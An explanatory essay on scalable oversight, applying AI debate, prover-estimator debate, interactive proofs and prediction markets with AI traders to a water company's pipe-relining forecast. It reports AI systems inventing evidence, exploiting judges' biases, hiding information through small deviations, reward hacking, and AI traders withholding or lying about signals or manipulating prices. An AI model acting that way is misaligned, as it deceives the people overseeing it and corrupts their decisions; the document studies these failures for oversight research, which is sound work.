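In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly. Each debater faces an equally capable rival that is rewarded for winning. The rival therefore has a reason to search the debater's argument for lies and other flaws, including those the judge would miss, and to explain them in terms the judge can check.

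Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from programming. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and a second claims that a function in the change returns the wrong value. The first system traces through the function to defend it. The second objects to a step that relies on a software library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company runs a different version of the library. A person can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

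### Attacking one part of a forecast

Suppose a forecaster gives Plan A an 81 percent chance of success. The plan succeeds only if the contractor finishes relining the oldest mains within two years and the lining then keeps leakage down until year five. The forecaster gives the first stage a 90 percent chance of success, and the second a 90 percent chance if the first succeeds. Multiplying the two gives 81 percent.

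An opponent can dispute only the second stage, pointing out that the manufacturer tested the lining on new pipes, whereas the company's mains are a century old and badly corroded. If the engineer accepts 50 percent for that stage, the total falls to 45 percent. If Plan B's forecast stands at 60 percent, this objection alone would change which plan the engineer approves. Because the correction comes before the decision, the opponent could make it just as well against a forecast for a plan that the company goes on to reject, whereas zero-sum scoring has trouble with such forecasts.

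But the opponent wins if the engineer accepts 50 percent, whether or not that figure is right. How much the engineer can trust the result depends on how much of the argument they can check today.

The engineer can check much of it, for example by redoing the multiplication and looking up which pipes the manufacturer used. If the forecaster has told the finance department that the lining has a one in four chance of failing early, it can't also claim a 90 percent chance that the lining will last. The engineer can also compare the forecast with base rates. If 11 of 20 utilities that relined corroded mains kept leakage down for five years, a forecast of 90 percent needs a good explanation.

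The remaining question is whether this company's mains will behave like those of the other 20 utilities. Two debaters could agree on every fact, yet one could give the second stage a 50 percent chance of success and the other 60 percent. Only the outcome can provide evidence about which forecast is better, and that evidence is weak, because success is only 1.2 times as likely under 60 percent as under 50. On this part of the forecast, a debate rewards the more persuasive debater. The company could also score both debaters when the results come in, which would give them some reason to be accurate, but all the limits of zero-sum scoring would apply again.

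### How little the judge has to read

Even a checkable argument may take more time than the engineer has. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure this cost as the smallest number of bits, or single yes-or-no items, that a judge has to inspect to reach the right verdict. They keep the number low through cross-examination. One debater writes out every step of a computation, and the other points to a single step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the location of the alleged error, then the result of that step and its two inputs. For a computation with *s* steps, this takes at most

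$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits, or about 23 for a million steps.

They also prove that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the question's size. These are roughly the problems a computer could solve with moderate memory and unlimited time. So if the 81 percent came from a simulation of the pipe network, an opponent would need to show the engineer only the step that went wrong.

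The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who always find the faulty step if there is one. Real forecasters have limited computing power, so a dishonest one can hide a mistake from its rival. Even a simulation with no faulty steps can be a poor model of the pipes.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Many forms of debate repeatedly break a claim into smaller ones until the judge can settle one of them. In 2020 Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater can exploit this by breaking an easy question into smaller questions that are too hard for anyone to answer, which is called the obfuscated arguments problem.

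The standard example of an obfuscated argument uses the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that this number isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges, and says that no range contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one range does, but the honest debater has to pick one to attack, and will almost certainly pick a wrong one and lose. In Barnes's experiments, debaters arrived at obfuscated arguments without anyone suggesting them.

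Forecasts are vulnerable in the same way. Suppose a plan depends on 10,000 pipe joints, and the forecaster claims that each will hold. Records from other cities make it almost certain that some will fail, but nobody can say which. An opponent that has to name a bad joint will lose. If it can answer with probabilities, it can give each joint a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Assuming joints fail independently, the chance that all of them hold is then below 1 in 20,000.

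An earlier remedy required debaters to write out their entire argument in a form that a person could judge. This keeps them from hiding flaws in the argument, but it also loses much of the reduction in work that made debate attractive.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead give the two debaters different jobs. The prover answers the question and breaks its answer into smaller claims, while the estimator says how likely each claim is to be true. The prover also chooses which claim to examine further, which its opponent did in earlier methods. This suits forecasting because an estimator that doubts the lining can put it at 50 percent without having to prove that it will fail.

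Applied to the water company, the debate would go as follows.

1. The prover claims that Plan A will succeed, and the estimator puts the chance at 45 percent. The prover receives a small initial reward if a random draw with that probability agrees with its answer.
2. The prover says whether 45 percent is too low, too high or about right. Here it says "too low". It then splits its claim into the two stages and states that both must succeed.
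3. The estimator gives probabilities for the two stages, including how one depends on the other.
4. A random draw from these probabilities makes each stage succeed or fail. If the estimator has put both at 90 percent, Plan A succeeds in 81 percent of draws. The prover was right that 45 percent was too low by the estimator's own figures, so it gains 0.36 on average (multiplied by the stakes for that round), and the estimator loses the same amount.
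5. The prover picks one stage, and the process repeats with the estimator's probability for that stage. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly, and this judgement replaces the random draw.

The estimator can avoid the loss in step 4 by giving the stages probabilities of 90 and 50 percent, which is consistent with 45 percent overall. The prover would then argue that 50 percent is too low for the second stage, supporting this with smaller claims until it reached one the engineer could settle. If the estimator had given that claim a probability of 50 percent and the engineer found it true, the prover would gain 0.5. Because the stakes rise each round, an honest prover that finally exposes the estimator's error gains more than it lost in earlier rounds.

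Obfuscation now gains the prover very little. Suppose the prover hides one false claim among ten, and neither debater knows which it is. The estimator gives each claim a 10 percent chance of being false. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover repeats the trick in the next round, the error falls to about 0.01. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in general, an estimator with only moderately more computing power than the prover can find probabilities that the prover can't tell apart from the truth. The computing power needed grows exponentially with the number of claims in each split, so the splits have to be small.

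### Why the argument has to be stable

Honest provers pay for this protection. An estimator can defeat an argument by lowering its probabilities for many claims at once, and some correct arguments can't withstand that. The guarantee for an honest prover therefore covers only stable arguments, in which small errors in the smaller claims have little effect on the conclusion. Suppose the answer to each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if

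$$\Pr(\text{the conclusion changes}) \leq \rho\,\varepsilon$$

for every ε, however the errors are related. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which left a mistake in the main theorem. The version of July 2026 corrects it.

For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion follows the majority. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. If a random quarter were wrong, each favourable study would have a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong and the conclusion would certainly change, so ρ is 4.

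By the same definition, ρ is 2 for a plan with two stages that must both succeed and 10,000 for a plan that needs 10,000 joints to hold. A forecast that depends on a long chain of conditions is therefore a poor candidate for this kind of debate, even if it is correct. The engineer's question allows a lower ρ, because leakage can fall below the legal limit even if some joints fail. If 60 improved districts out of 100 would be enough, a forecaster that argues for 80 has a ρ of about 4.

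The reward for being right shrinks quickly as debates get longer. With a ρ of 4 and five rounds of splitting, developers would need on the order of a thousand debates to get a useful training signal. The guarantee against dishonest provers also holds on average over many questions, so it gives less assurance to an engineer making one large decision.

If a prover has no stable argument, the rules favour rejecting its claim, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe as erring on the side of safety. That is reasonable when deciding whether to believe an AI system's answer, but less reasonable when deciding whether to repair a pipe. An engineer who rejects a good plan has to choose another one or leave the old mains leaking.

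### Objecting to fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler method that gives a guarantee for each individual question. One debater splits its claim into smaller claims and says which of them are true. The opponent can either win at once by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the smaller claims, or pick one of them for closer examination.

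Suppose a debater claims that 66 of 99 published papers support an assumption, and that a majority would be enough to justify it. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it. An opponent that picks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of finding a false claim. If the debater relies on only 50 of the 99 papers, a single paper that doesn't support the assumption would overturn the majority, and the opponent can object to the argument for that reason alone.

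An honest debater does best by following the rules whatever its rival does, so it doesn't need to work out a reply to the rival's particular strategy. With three levels of splitting and a ρ of 4, one run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie, and repeating the debate raises that chance. If each split contained 99 claims, checking everything would mean going through 970,299 claims. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box, a source of answers with no known structure.

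Forecasts fit this method less naturally because it requires every claim to be true or false. A debater would have to turn "50 percent" into a claim like "at least half of comparable relining projects lasted five years". The engineer could check the count, but would still have to decide which projects are comparable.

### Proofs without a rival

All of these guarantees depend on an honest debater to expose a dishonest one. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead develops interactive proofs, in which a single AI system must convince the judge by answering a series of challenges. Earlier theory rules out a general method of this kind for computations that consult an outside source, such as human judgement or the web. The paper therefore covers only cases where the result holds even if a small share of the source's answers are wrong, or where the source has a particular algebraic form, which a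 database can be converted into. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) continues the work on results that hold despite such errors.

With such a proof, the engineer could confirm that a forecaster had calculated its figure correctly from a database of past relining projects, and would not need a second forecaster. The proof would not show that those projects are a good guide to this city's pipes.

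### Steering the judge with true statements

A debater can also influence the judge while winning honestly. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them, and in what order.

In their formal example, a debater reports a long series of probabilities, and loses if its opponent challenges a report that the judge then finds too far from the truth. The debater can safely make smaller deviations and use them to convey information about a question nobody asked it. Each report reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose a check for deviations that persist over several rounds, which limits this particular strategy but gives the judge more work.

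Small deviations can matter even more in a forecast if the judge accepts them too readily. Suppose the engineer accepts any figure within five percentage points of the 90 percent for each stage. Two figures of 85 percent multiply to about 72 percent, and two of 95 percent to about 90, so a debater could move the overall forecast by 18 points without making a claim the engineer would reject. The debater could also defend an accurate forecast for Plan A using only facts that make a competing supplier look unreliable, and so influence the company's next contract.

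### Experiments with AI judges

The early experiments gave the debaters information that the judges lacked. In a 2024 test that Quanta Magazine describes, AI judges without expert knowledge were right 76 percent of the time after debates between models trained to be persuasive, compared with 54 percent without debate. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al.) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Debate did better on every task when the researchers picked the consultant's side at random. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when only the debaters could read the relevant text, but the results were mixed when nobody had hidden information. A forecaster may well have read thousands of reports that the engineer hasn't, and debate could bring out the important ones, but none of them contains the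 answer about year five.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) looked more closely at judges who can see everything. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Compared with consultancy, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairings of model and judge, and made no measurable difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions, and most of the gain came from judges rejecting wrong ones.

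The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its objections. In the two pairings without a gain, judges tended to summarize the critic's opinion and treat it as evidence. Further rounds of argument produced no measurable gain over a single critique. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings can't establish a general rule, but this one would be easy to apply. An engineer could ask for one written objection to each forecast and then look up the trial it cites.

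Debate may also hold up better than other kinds of oversight as models improve. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used the Elo system from chess to rate many models as debaters and as judges. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, more capable models got higher ratings as judges but about the same ratings as debaters. Two other question sets showed a similar pattern, but on a fourth neither rating changed much with capability.

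They then calculated what would happen if a trusted model oversaw a somewhat stronger one, which then oversaw a stronger one still. They set the gap between the first overseer and the final system at 400 Elo points, which would give the stronger side about a 91 percent chance of winning an ordinary match. With the best number of steps, the whole chain would succeed 51.7 percent of the time using debate, and between 9.4 and 13.5 percent of the time in three other oversight games. Debate would fail more often with stronger systems. The calculation assumes that the debaters really oppose each other and don't cooperate to deceive the judge.

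### When the incentive to win does harm

Competition between debaters can leave a judge worse off than no debate. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested how well pairs of different models found mistakes in answers written by GPT-4. The potential gain was large because the models tended to make different mistakes. A judge that picked the right side whenever either model was correct would have removed between 18 and 77 percent of the better model's errors. But in four of the six pairs, having the models argue opposing sides scored 14 to 45 points lower than using the stronger model alone, on a measure that gives extra weight to catching every mistake. The debaters invented evidence and made overconfident claims.

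Chen and colleagues explain this with a simple game in which debaters lose nothing by making an argument and care only about the verdict. In one possible equilibrium, the arguments carry no information and a sensible judge ignores them. Competition alone may therefore help, but it isn't guaranteed to. A judge who believes uninformative arguments can do worse than one who never heard them.

Their alternative is a collaborative debate, in which both models are told to supply missing evidence, concede correct points and look for weaknesses in their own claims. The models must also quote their evidence word for word so that software can check the quotations. This was the only debate format in the comparison that did better on average than the stronger model alone.

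This is useful for getting more out of models that are trying to help, but it doesn't solve the engineer's problem. The proof that collaboration works assumes that both debaters want to inform the judge, and an overseer can't assume that of an untrusted forecaster. Prompting a forecaster to be honest doesn't give it an incentive to be. The check on quotations is still worth keeping because it would also catch invented evidence in a competitive debate.

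The models in that study followed instructions and had no training in debate. Such training could teach them, through a judge's verdicts, which arguments win. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, compared with a standard method that rewards a model according to another model's ratings. They also cite a mathematics experiment in which debate training made answers more accurate but taught debaters to exploit the weaker model judging them.

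### Experiments with human judges

Carro and colleagues also ran experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the safety of "mirror life". Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Before and after reading the debate, the judges chose which statement they believed. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken view of the topic.

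Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. A single adviser made no significant difference (51.3 percent before, 48.8 percent after). Weighted voting among several judges gave the best result, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. AI judges gained less consistently. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, though that fall could be due to chance.

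This is good evidence that people can learn from a debate between AI systems. It is weaker evidence that the verdict is reliable, because individual judges choosing between only two statements were still wrong more than 40 percent of the time. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit extends to related questions, but the increase in accuracy on those questions, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, had a p-value of 1.0 and so provides no real support for that conclusion.

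Debaters can also exploit the judge's biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater tried to do this. Two of the eight judges who based their decision on inconsistencies in the story under debate sided with that debater, compared with 63 percent of the other judges. Eight judges are too few to be conclusive, but the result gives some support to checking for inconsistencies, which an engineer can also do with a forecast. Judges who alluded to a bias chose the biased debater about as often as those who didn't, so noticing the bias didn't seem to help.

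### Tests on real forecasts

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which AI models argue opposite sides of a forecast before a judge. Debate research has mostly used questions that already have an answer, so it measures how well judges identify the correct answer rather than how well they estimate probabilities.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) reports the nearest test. The researchers used 100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket that resolved after the training data of their model, Claude Opus 4.6, ended. In the arrangement they call debate, three copies of the model saw one another's forecasts and revised their own over two rounds. The copies were not assigned opposing sides, and no judge decided between them. The researchers compared this with four other arrangements, including a plain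 average of three independent forecasts. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no statistically significant differences between the arrangements. Every copy could look up the market's price history, which may have left little for discussion to add.

Other tests are less similar to this proposal. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) had models review one another's forecasts cooperatively, which improved accuracy for groups of different models but not for groups of identical ones. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) included a prompt that asked one model to write a three-turn debate between two sides and then analyse it, so there was no rival with a reason to expose the model's mistakes.

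A direct test would be fairly simple to design. A judge would give a probability, read a debate between two models with opposing incentives, and give a second probability. Researchers would score both probabilities against the outcome and repeat the test with a single adviser. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that detecting even a fairly substantial difference in accuracy takes about 350 resolved forecasts per arrangement. Short-term questions could supply that many, but five-year forecasts about water mains would take much longer.

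## Letting AI forecasters trade in a market

A forecaster wins a debate by persuading the engineer, even if its forecast for year five is wrong. A prediction market instead pays forecasters according to what happens. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event occurs, so anyone can read the price as a probability. If a contract pays £1 when Plan A brings leakage below the limit, a price of 40 pence implies a 40 percent chance.

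Markets are also meant for forecasters that know different things, where zero-sum scoring offers no general guarantee. A trader that knows something the price doesn't reflect can profit by buying or selling, which moves the price towards the truth. The engineer can read the price before choosing a plan, although the traders have to wait five years for their money.

### What a trader earns by correcting a price

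A market with only a few traders can stall because nobody wants to take the other side of a trade. The economist Robin Hanson's market scoring rule avoids this by using an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell at a price set by a formula. In the logarithmic version, the price of a "Yes" share is

$$p = \frac{e^{\eta q_Y}}{e^{\eta q_Y} + e^{\eta q_N}}$$

where $q_Y$ and $q_N$ are the numbers of Yes and No shares that traders hold, and η controls how far each purchase moves the price. The rule pays a trader 1/η times the log score of the price it leaves behind, minus the log score of the price it found. A trader that cares only about its present trade therefore does best by moving the price to its own estimate.

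Suppose η is 0.01 and Plan A has an even chance of success. A forecaster trying to get the company to reject the plan has pushed the price from 0.50 down to 0.20. A second forecaster, which correctly estimates the chance of success, buys Yes shares until the price is back at 0.50. It buys 139 shares for £47 in total, paying more for each share than for the one before. If Plan A succeeds, the shares pay £139, for a profit of £92. If it fails, the second forecaster loses £47. On average, it gains £22 and the manipulator loses the same amount.

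The company can increase traders' potential gains and losses by lowering η. With η at 0.001, the same distortion would cost the manipulator £223 on average, and whoever corrected it would earn as much. But the company has to cover the market maker's losses, and this change raises the maximum loss from £69 to £693. Without this subsidy, a set of conditional markets would closely resemble zero-sum scoring.

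These sums apply only if the contract pays out. If the engineer rejects Plan A, the company has to cancel the trades and return the money. The second forecaster therefore profits only if it raises the price far enough to get Plan A approved. If it runs out of money before then, the manipulator gets the decision it wanted and loses nothing.

### When prices gather everything the traders know

Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, asks when trading brings the price to the value that traders would calculate if they pooled their information, which doesn't always happen. Suppose the new lining lasts only if its chemistry matches the metal of the pipes. One forecaster knows which of two metals the company used, another knows which of two linings the supplier will deliver, and all four combinations are equally likely. Each forecaster puts the chance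 of a match at 50 percent whatever it has learned, so neither has a reason to trade at a price of 0.50. The price stays there even though their combined information would show whether the lining matches the pipes.

Ostrovsky calls a contract non-separable if this can happen. Formally, there must be some set of starting probabilities and some price *v* such that

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \text{what trader } i \text{ knows}] = v$$

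for every trader *i* in every state of the world that they consider possible, even though the contract's true value *X* differs from *v* in at least one of those states. All other contracts are separable. Ostrovsky proves that the price of a separable contract converges to its pooled-information value in every equilibrium, whether the traders plan ahead or think only about their next trade. For a non-separable contract, there are starting probabilities and an equilibrium in which it does not.

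The proof uses an imaginary outsider who watches every trade and knows the traders' strategies. The outsider's beliefs must eventually settle, because nobody can predict which way new evidence will move a well-formed belief. Suppose they settle while the outsider is still unsure what the contract is worth. Separability then means that at least one trader could expect to profit from changing the price, and that this profit doesn't shrink towards zero as trading goes on. A trader that kept passing up such a profit would not be maximising its earnings, so the market would not be in equilibrium.

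Many useful contracts are separable, including any that pays in exactly one state of the world and any whose value is the sum of the traders' signals. For example, a contract on Plan A's success is separable if the plan needs three conditions to hold and each forecaster knows about one of them.

The theorem also assumes that traders start from the same probabilities, want only to make money in the market, and can keep trading indefinitely. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) point out that small changes in what traders know can make a separable contract non-separable. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that even separable contracts can fail if some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike bets with unclear odds. The market maker's opening price, which is set without any information, can then affect the result. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis confirmed this in an experiment.

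### AI traders with private information

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested the theorem's prediction on language models. Three AI traders each received £1,000 and took turns trading a contract on whether a company's profits would exceed a million. The answer depended on three yes-or-no signals about sales in different countries, each with an even chance of being "yes". Every trader knew the rules and some of the signals, and the traders' combined information always settled the question. The market used the logarithmic rule with η set to 0.01, and the prompts listed how various trades would move the price, so the models didn't have to calculate this.

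All four versions of the task used separable contracts, so in theory they should have worked equally well. They differed in how much a trader had to infer from the others' trades.

| Difficulty | Signals each trader sees | Contract pays if | Actual signals | Correct prices after each trader's first turn | Median final price of the correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Its own | At least two are "yes" | Yes, yes, yes | 0.75, 1, 1 | Almost 1 |
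| Medium | Its own | All three are "yes" | Yes, yes, no | 0.25, 0.50, 0 | Almost 1 |
| Hard | Its own | All three are "yes" | Yes, yes, yes | 0.25, 0.50, 1 | 0.73 |
| Very hard | The other two | Exactly two are "yes" | Yes, yes, yes | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 |

In the hard version, the first trader knows that its signal is "yes" and that the other two have a one in four chance of both being "yes", so it should set the price at 0.25. If its signal were "no", it would have set the price at zero. The second trader can therefore infer the first signal, combine it with its own and set the price at 0.50, and the third can work out that all three are "yes".

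The very hard version is based on a well-known logic puzzle in which people see the dirt on one another's faces but not on their own. Each trader sees two "yes" signals and has to work out the remaining one, which decides whether the contract pays. The first trader sets the price at 0.50. Had it seen two "no" signals, it would have known that the contract was worthless, so its trade rules that out. The second trader leaves the price at 0.50. If the signal hidden from the third trader had been "no", the second trader could have deduced that exactly two signals were "yes" and would have raised the price to 1. The third trader can therefore conclude from the unchanged price that all three signals are "yes" and the contract is worth nothing.

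The first wave, in January 2026, had 1,772 markets and used eight models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and two open-weight families. Galanis grouped the models into twelve teams, eight with three copies of one model and four with a mixture. The median price of the correct outcome was 0.91 overall, but it fell to the level of a coin toss in the very hard version. Success in the medium version is weak evidence of inference, because the last trader to move had seen the "no" signal and could find the answer without help.

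Many markets also failed in ways the medians don't show. Even in the easy version, only 68.5 percent of markets ended within 0.1 of the true value. In the very hard version, 30.3 percent ended more than 0.9 away from it, which means the traders had become nearly certain of the wrong answer. Teams of more capable models had fewer of these extreme errors but did no better in the typical market. Galanis compares the pattern with experiments on people, who seldom manage more than two steps of reasoning about what others know.

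Traders didn't reliably make money by correcting prices, either. On average, they lost £46. Those that traded first lost about £58, those that traded second lost about £100, and those that traded third gained about £20. Gemini 3 Flash was the only model in the first wave to make a profit. More capable traders earned more, and traders earned less when their rivals were more capable.

### What the traders kept to themselves

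In half of the markets, the traders could post public comments. Three truthful comments would have settled the question, but allowing comments did not make prices measurably more accurate. The experiment was large enough to detect a fairly small effect on the average error. Longer markets, with up to nine rounds, didn't help either.

Many traders held information back. The models' private notes explaining their trades averaged 83.5 words, while their public comments averaged 40. This is weak evidence of secrecy, since a private explanation would naturally be longer. Galanis therefore had Gemini 3 Flash classify each comment by whether the trader revealed its signal, withheld it or lied about it. Traders withheld their signals or lied about them more often in the harder versions.

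Galanis also told some traders to maximise their profit over all rounds and others to consider only the current one. Telling traders to think ahead had no measurable effect on prices or on lying, although the data could rule out only a large effect on the average error. The comments suggest that the models weren't planning. Markets could last 3, 6 or 9 rounds, and the models became more open in each of those rounds, even when the prompt said the market would last nine. The first two traders were not clearly more open on their own last turn, when honesty could no longer reduce their profit.

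In a second wave of 1,728 markets, Galanis gave the traders a summary of the first wave's results, which included the finding that public comments make no difference to accuracy. Accuracy did not improve, and the traders withheld information and lied more often.

The lack of planning offers little reassurance, because the comment analysis covers only the January models. In April 2026 Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows the share of markets that ended within 0.1 of the true value.

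| Difficulty | All January teams | Four most capable January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68.5% | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 69.3% | 86.8% | 100% |
| Very hard | 18.7% | 22.2% | 16.7% |

In the hard version, the April teams succeeded in 51.4 percent of markets, compared with 43.8 percent for the best January teams. In the very hard version they succeeded no more often, but they were confidently wrong in only 10.4 percent of markets, compared with 30.3 percent for all January teams. Two thirds of their markets ended near 0.50.

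Such a price could still mislead the engineer. A price of 0.50 for Plan A might mean that the plan has an even chance, or that the traders together have enough information to tell that it will succeed but haven't worked this out. If Plan B's price is 0.60, the engineer will choose Plan B in both cases.

The experiment provides little evidence about deliberate manipulation, because no trader had a stake in the final price beyond its own profits. The nearest test was varying the opening price, which Galanis set at 0.30, 0.50 or 0.70. This had no detectable effect on the average error, but it is the weakest of the null results because the design could not have detected even a moderate one. In the very hard version, an opening price closer to the truth made the worst markets worse.

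### How long a distorted price lasts

Much of the evidence on manipulation comes from studies of human traders. In a laboratory experiment that Hanson, Oprea and Porter published in 2006, some traders had an incentive to push the price in one direction. Prices were no less accurate, because the other traders adjusted the offers they were willing to accept. Hanson and Oprea later argued that a manipulator can improve accuracy, because the manipulator's bad trades let other traders profit more from finding out the truth.

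Traders can adjust for manipulation only if they have some idea which way the manipulator is pushing. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested what happens when they don't. They used 817 markets on Manifold, a platform where users trade in a currency they could donate to charity at the time. For each market, the researchers randomly chose whether to buy enough shares to raise the price by five percentage points, buy enough to lower it by five, or do nothing. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

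The trades opened a ten-point gap between the markets they pushed up and those they pushed down. The gap narrowed to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. The researchers had excluded any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move.

Markets with more traders recovered faster. Those above the median number of traders undid 33 percent of the change within a week, compared with 17 percent for the rest. Markets undid 47 percent of the change when the forecasting site Metaculus had the same question, which let traders look up another estimate, and 23 percent when it did not, though this difference was only marginally significant. A smaller experiment with 110 markets, where traders could exchange their winnings for dollars, gave broadly similar results over six days.

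Rasooly and Rozzi explain the persistence with a model in which each trader's new belief is

$$\pi' = \lambda p + (1-\lambda)\pi$$

where π is the trader's earlier belief, *p* is the price, and λ is how much the trader learns from the price. If λ is 0, everyone treats a distorted price as a chance to profit. In a simulation with 11 traders of widely differing opinions, they undid about 40 percent of a five-point push. If λ is 1, everyone believes the new price and nobody corrects it. Larger groups, and traders who already agreed with one another, were harder to mislead.

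Galanis's traders could solve the harder problems only by learning from one another's trades, but in any market, traders that learn from prices can also be misled by a dishonest trade. Suppose Plan A works only if three conditions hold, each with an even chance. Each of three forecasters knows whether one of the conditions holds. The first knows that its condition holds, so an honest trade would move the price from 0.50 to 0.25. If it instead pushes the price to 0.01, the others will take this as proof that its condition has failed and leave the price there, even if their own conditions hold and the plan is therefore certain to work. With η at 0.01, the lie would cost the first forecaster about £60 on average compared with honesty, or nothing if the engineer rejects the plan and the company cancels the trades. The others could protect themselves by trusting the price less, but then they would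 also learn less from honest trades.

A five-point shift matters only when two plans are close. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that very large shifts would look less believable and fade sooner, but they made only one trade in each market, and a determined manipulator could keep trading. AI forecasters that copy market prices, as Good Judgment suspected some of doing, would be especially easy to mislead. An engineer could ask each forecaster for a private estimate before trading opens and compare the market price with those estimates.

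### Predicting what the overseer will conclude

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) uses the idea of a market to improve on debate. One AI model, the market maker, predicts what a person will think about a question after hearing the relevant arguments. A second model, the adversary, writes arguments to change that prediction. The models trade on the person's opinion, so no one has to wait years for the actual outcome.

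For the water company, the training would go as follows.

1. The market maker predicts that the engineer will end up giving Plan A a 70 percent chance of success.
2. The adversary looks for the argument that will move this prediction furthest. It points out that the manufacturer tested the lining only on new pipes.
3. The market maker lowers its prediction to 45 percent. The adversary then describes a utility that successfully relined mains a century old, and the prediction rises to 55 percent.
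4. The process repeats until the predictions stop changing. The engineer reads the arguments and gives a final estimate.

The market maker's score depends on how close each of its predictions came to the final estimate, and the adversary's score depends on how far each argument moved the prediction. After training, the company discards the adversary and keeps the market maker, which should be able to predict the engineer's considered opinion straight away.

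The argument for this outcome starts with a trader that can influence the event it is betting on. Suppose a Yes share costs 40 pence and the trader can raise the chance of "yes" to 60 percent. If it buys shares first, it can expect a 50 percent return. If it can instead lower the chance to 20 percent, it can buy No shares at 60 pence that will then be worth 80, a 33 percent return. The trader profits from any change, and earns more from a bigger change in the same direction. The price can therefore be stable only if it already reflects everything the trader could do. In Hubinger's scheme, the trader influences the event by making arguments, so a stable prediction is one that no further argument would change.

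Hubinger thinks this could improve on a two-sided debate because it considers every potentially convincing argument instead of only the best case for each of two positions. It also suits an overseer who trains an agent on approval, since the market maker would in effect predict what the engineer would approve after careful thought. But a stable opinion can still be wrong, and Hubinger accepts that some false arguments may remain more convincing than true ones even after a person has heard every reply. To make lies easier to expose, he would let the adversary question and inspect the earlier versions of itself that wrote the arguments.

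Both models also have to be myopic, meaning that each optimizes only its score for the current step. An adversary that planned ahead could release its evidence in small pieces to earn more in total. Hubinger considers this condition an advantage, because checking whether a model plans beyond one step may be easier than checking how far ahead it plans.

### Whether the predictions would settle on the truth

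Commenters on Hubinger's post raised several problems. One is that the person has to reach the right answer from the arguments, while a debate judge only has to decide which side is better. Suppose the question is the sum of a long list of numbers, and the person can add only two at a time. A debate judge would need to check only the step where the two sides disagree, but in the market the adversary would have to take the person through the whole list.

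Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the market maker's own predictions in its argument. It could quote the market maker's totals for the two halves of the list, and the person would only have to add them. If the market maker is right about shorter lists, it will then learn to be right about longer ones.

This makes the person depend on figures they can't check. A commenter noted that the reasoning might also be circular, with the market maker's belief that 2 + 5 = 8 supporting its belief that 8 − 5 = 2, and vice versa. Sums avoid this because each half is simpler than the whole. It is less clear what the simpler version of a forecast about water mains would be.

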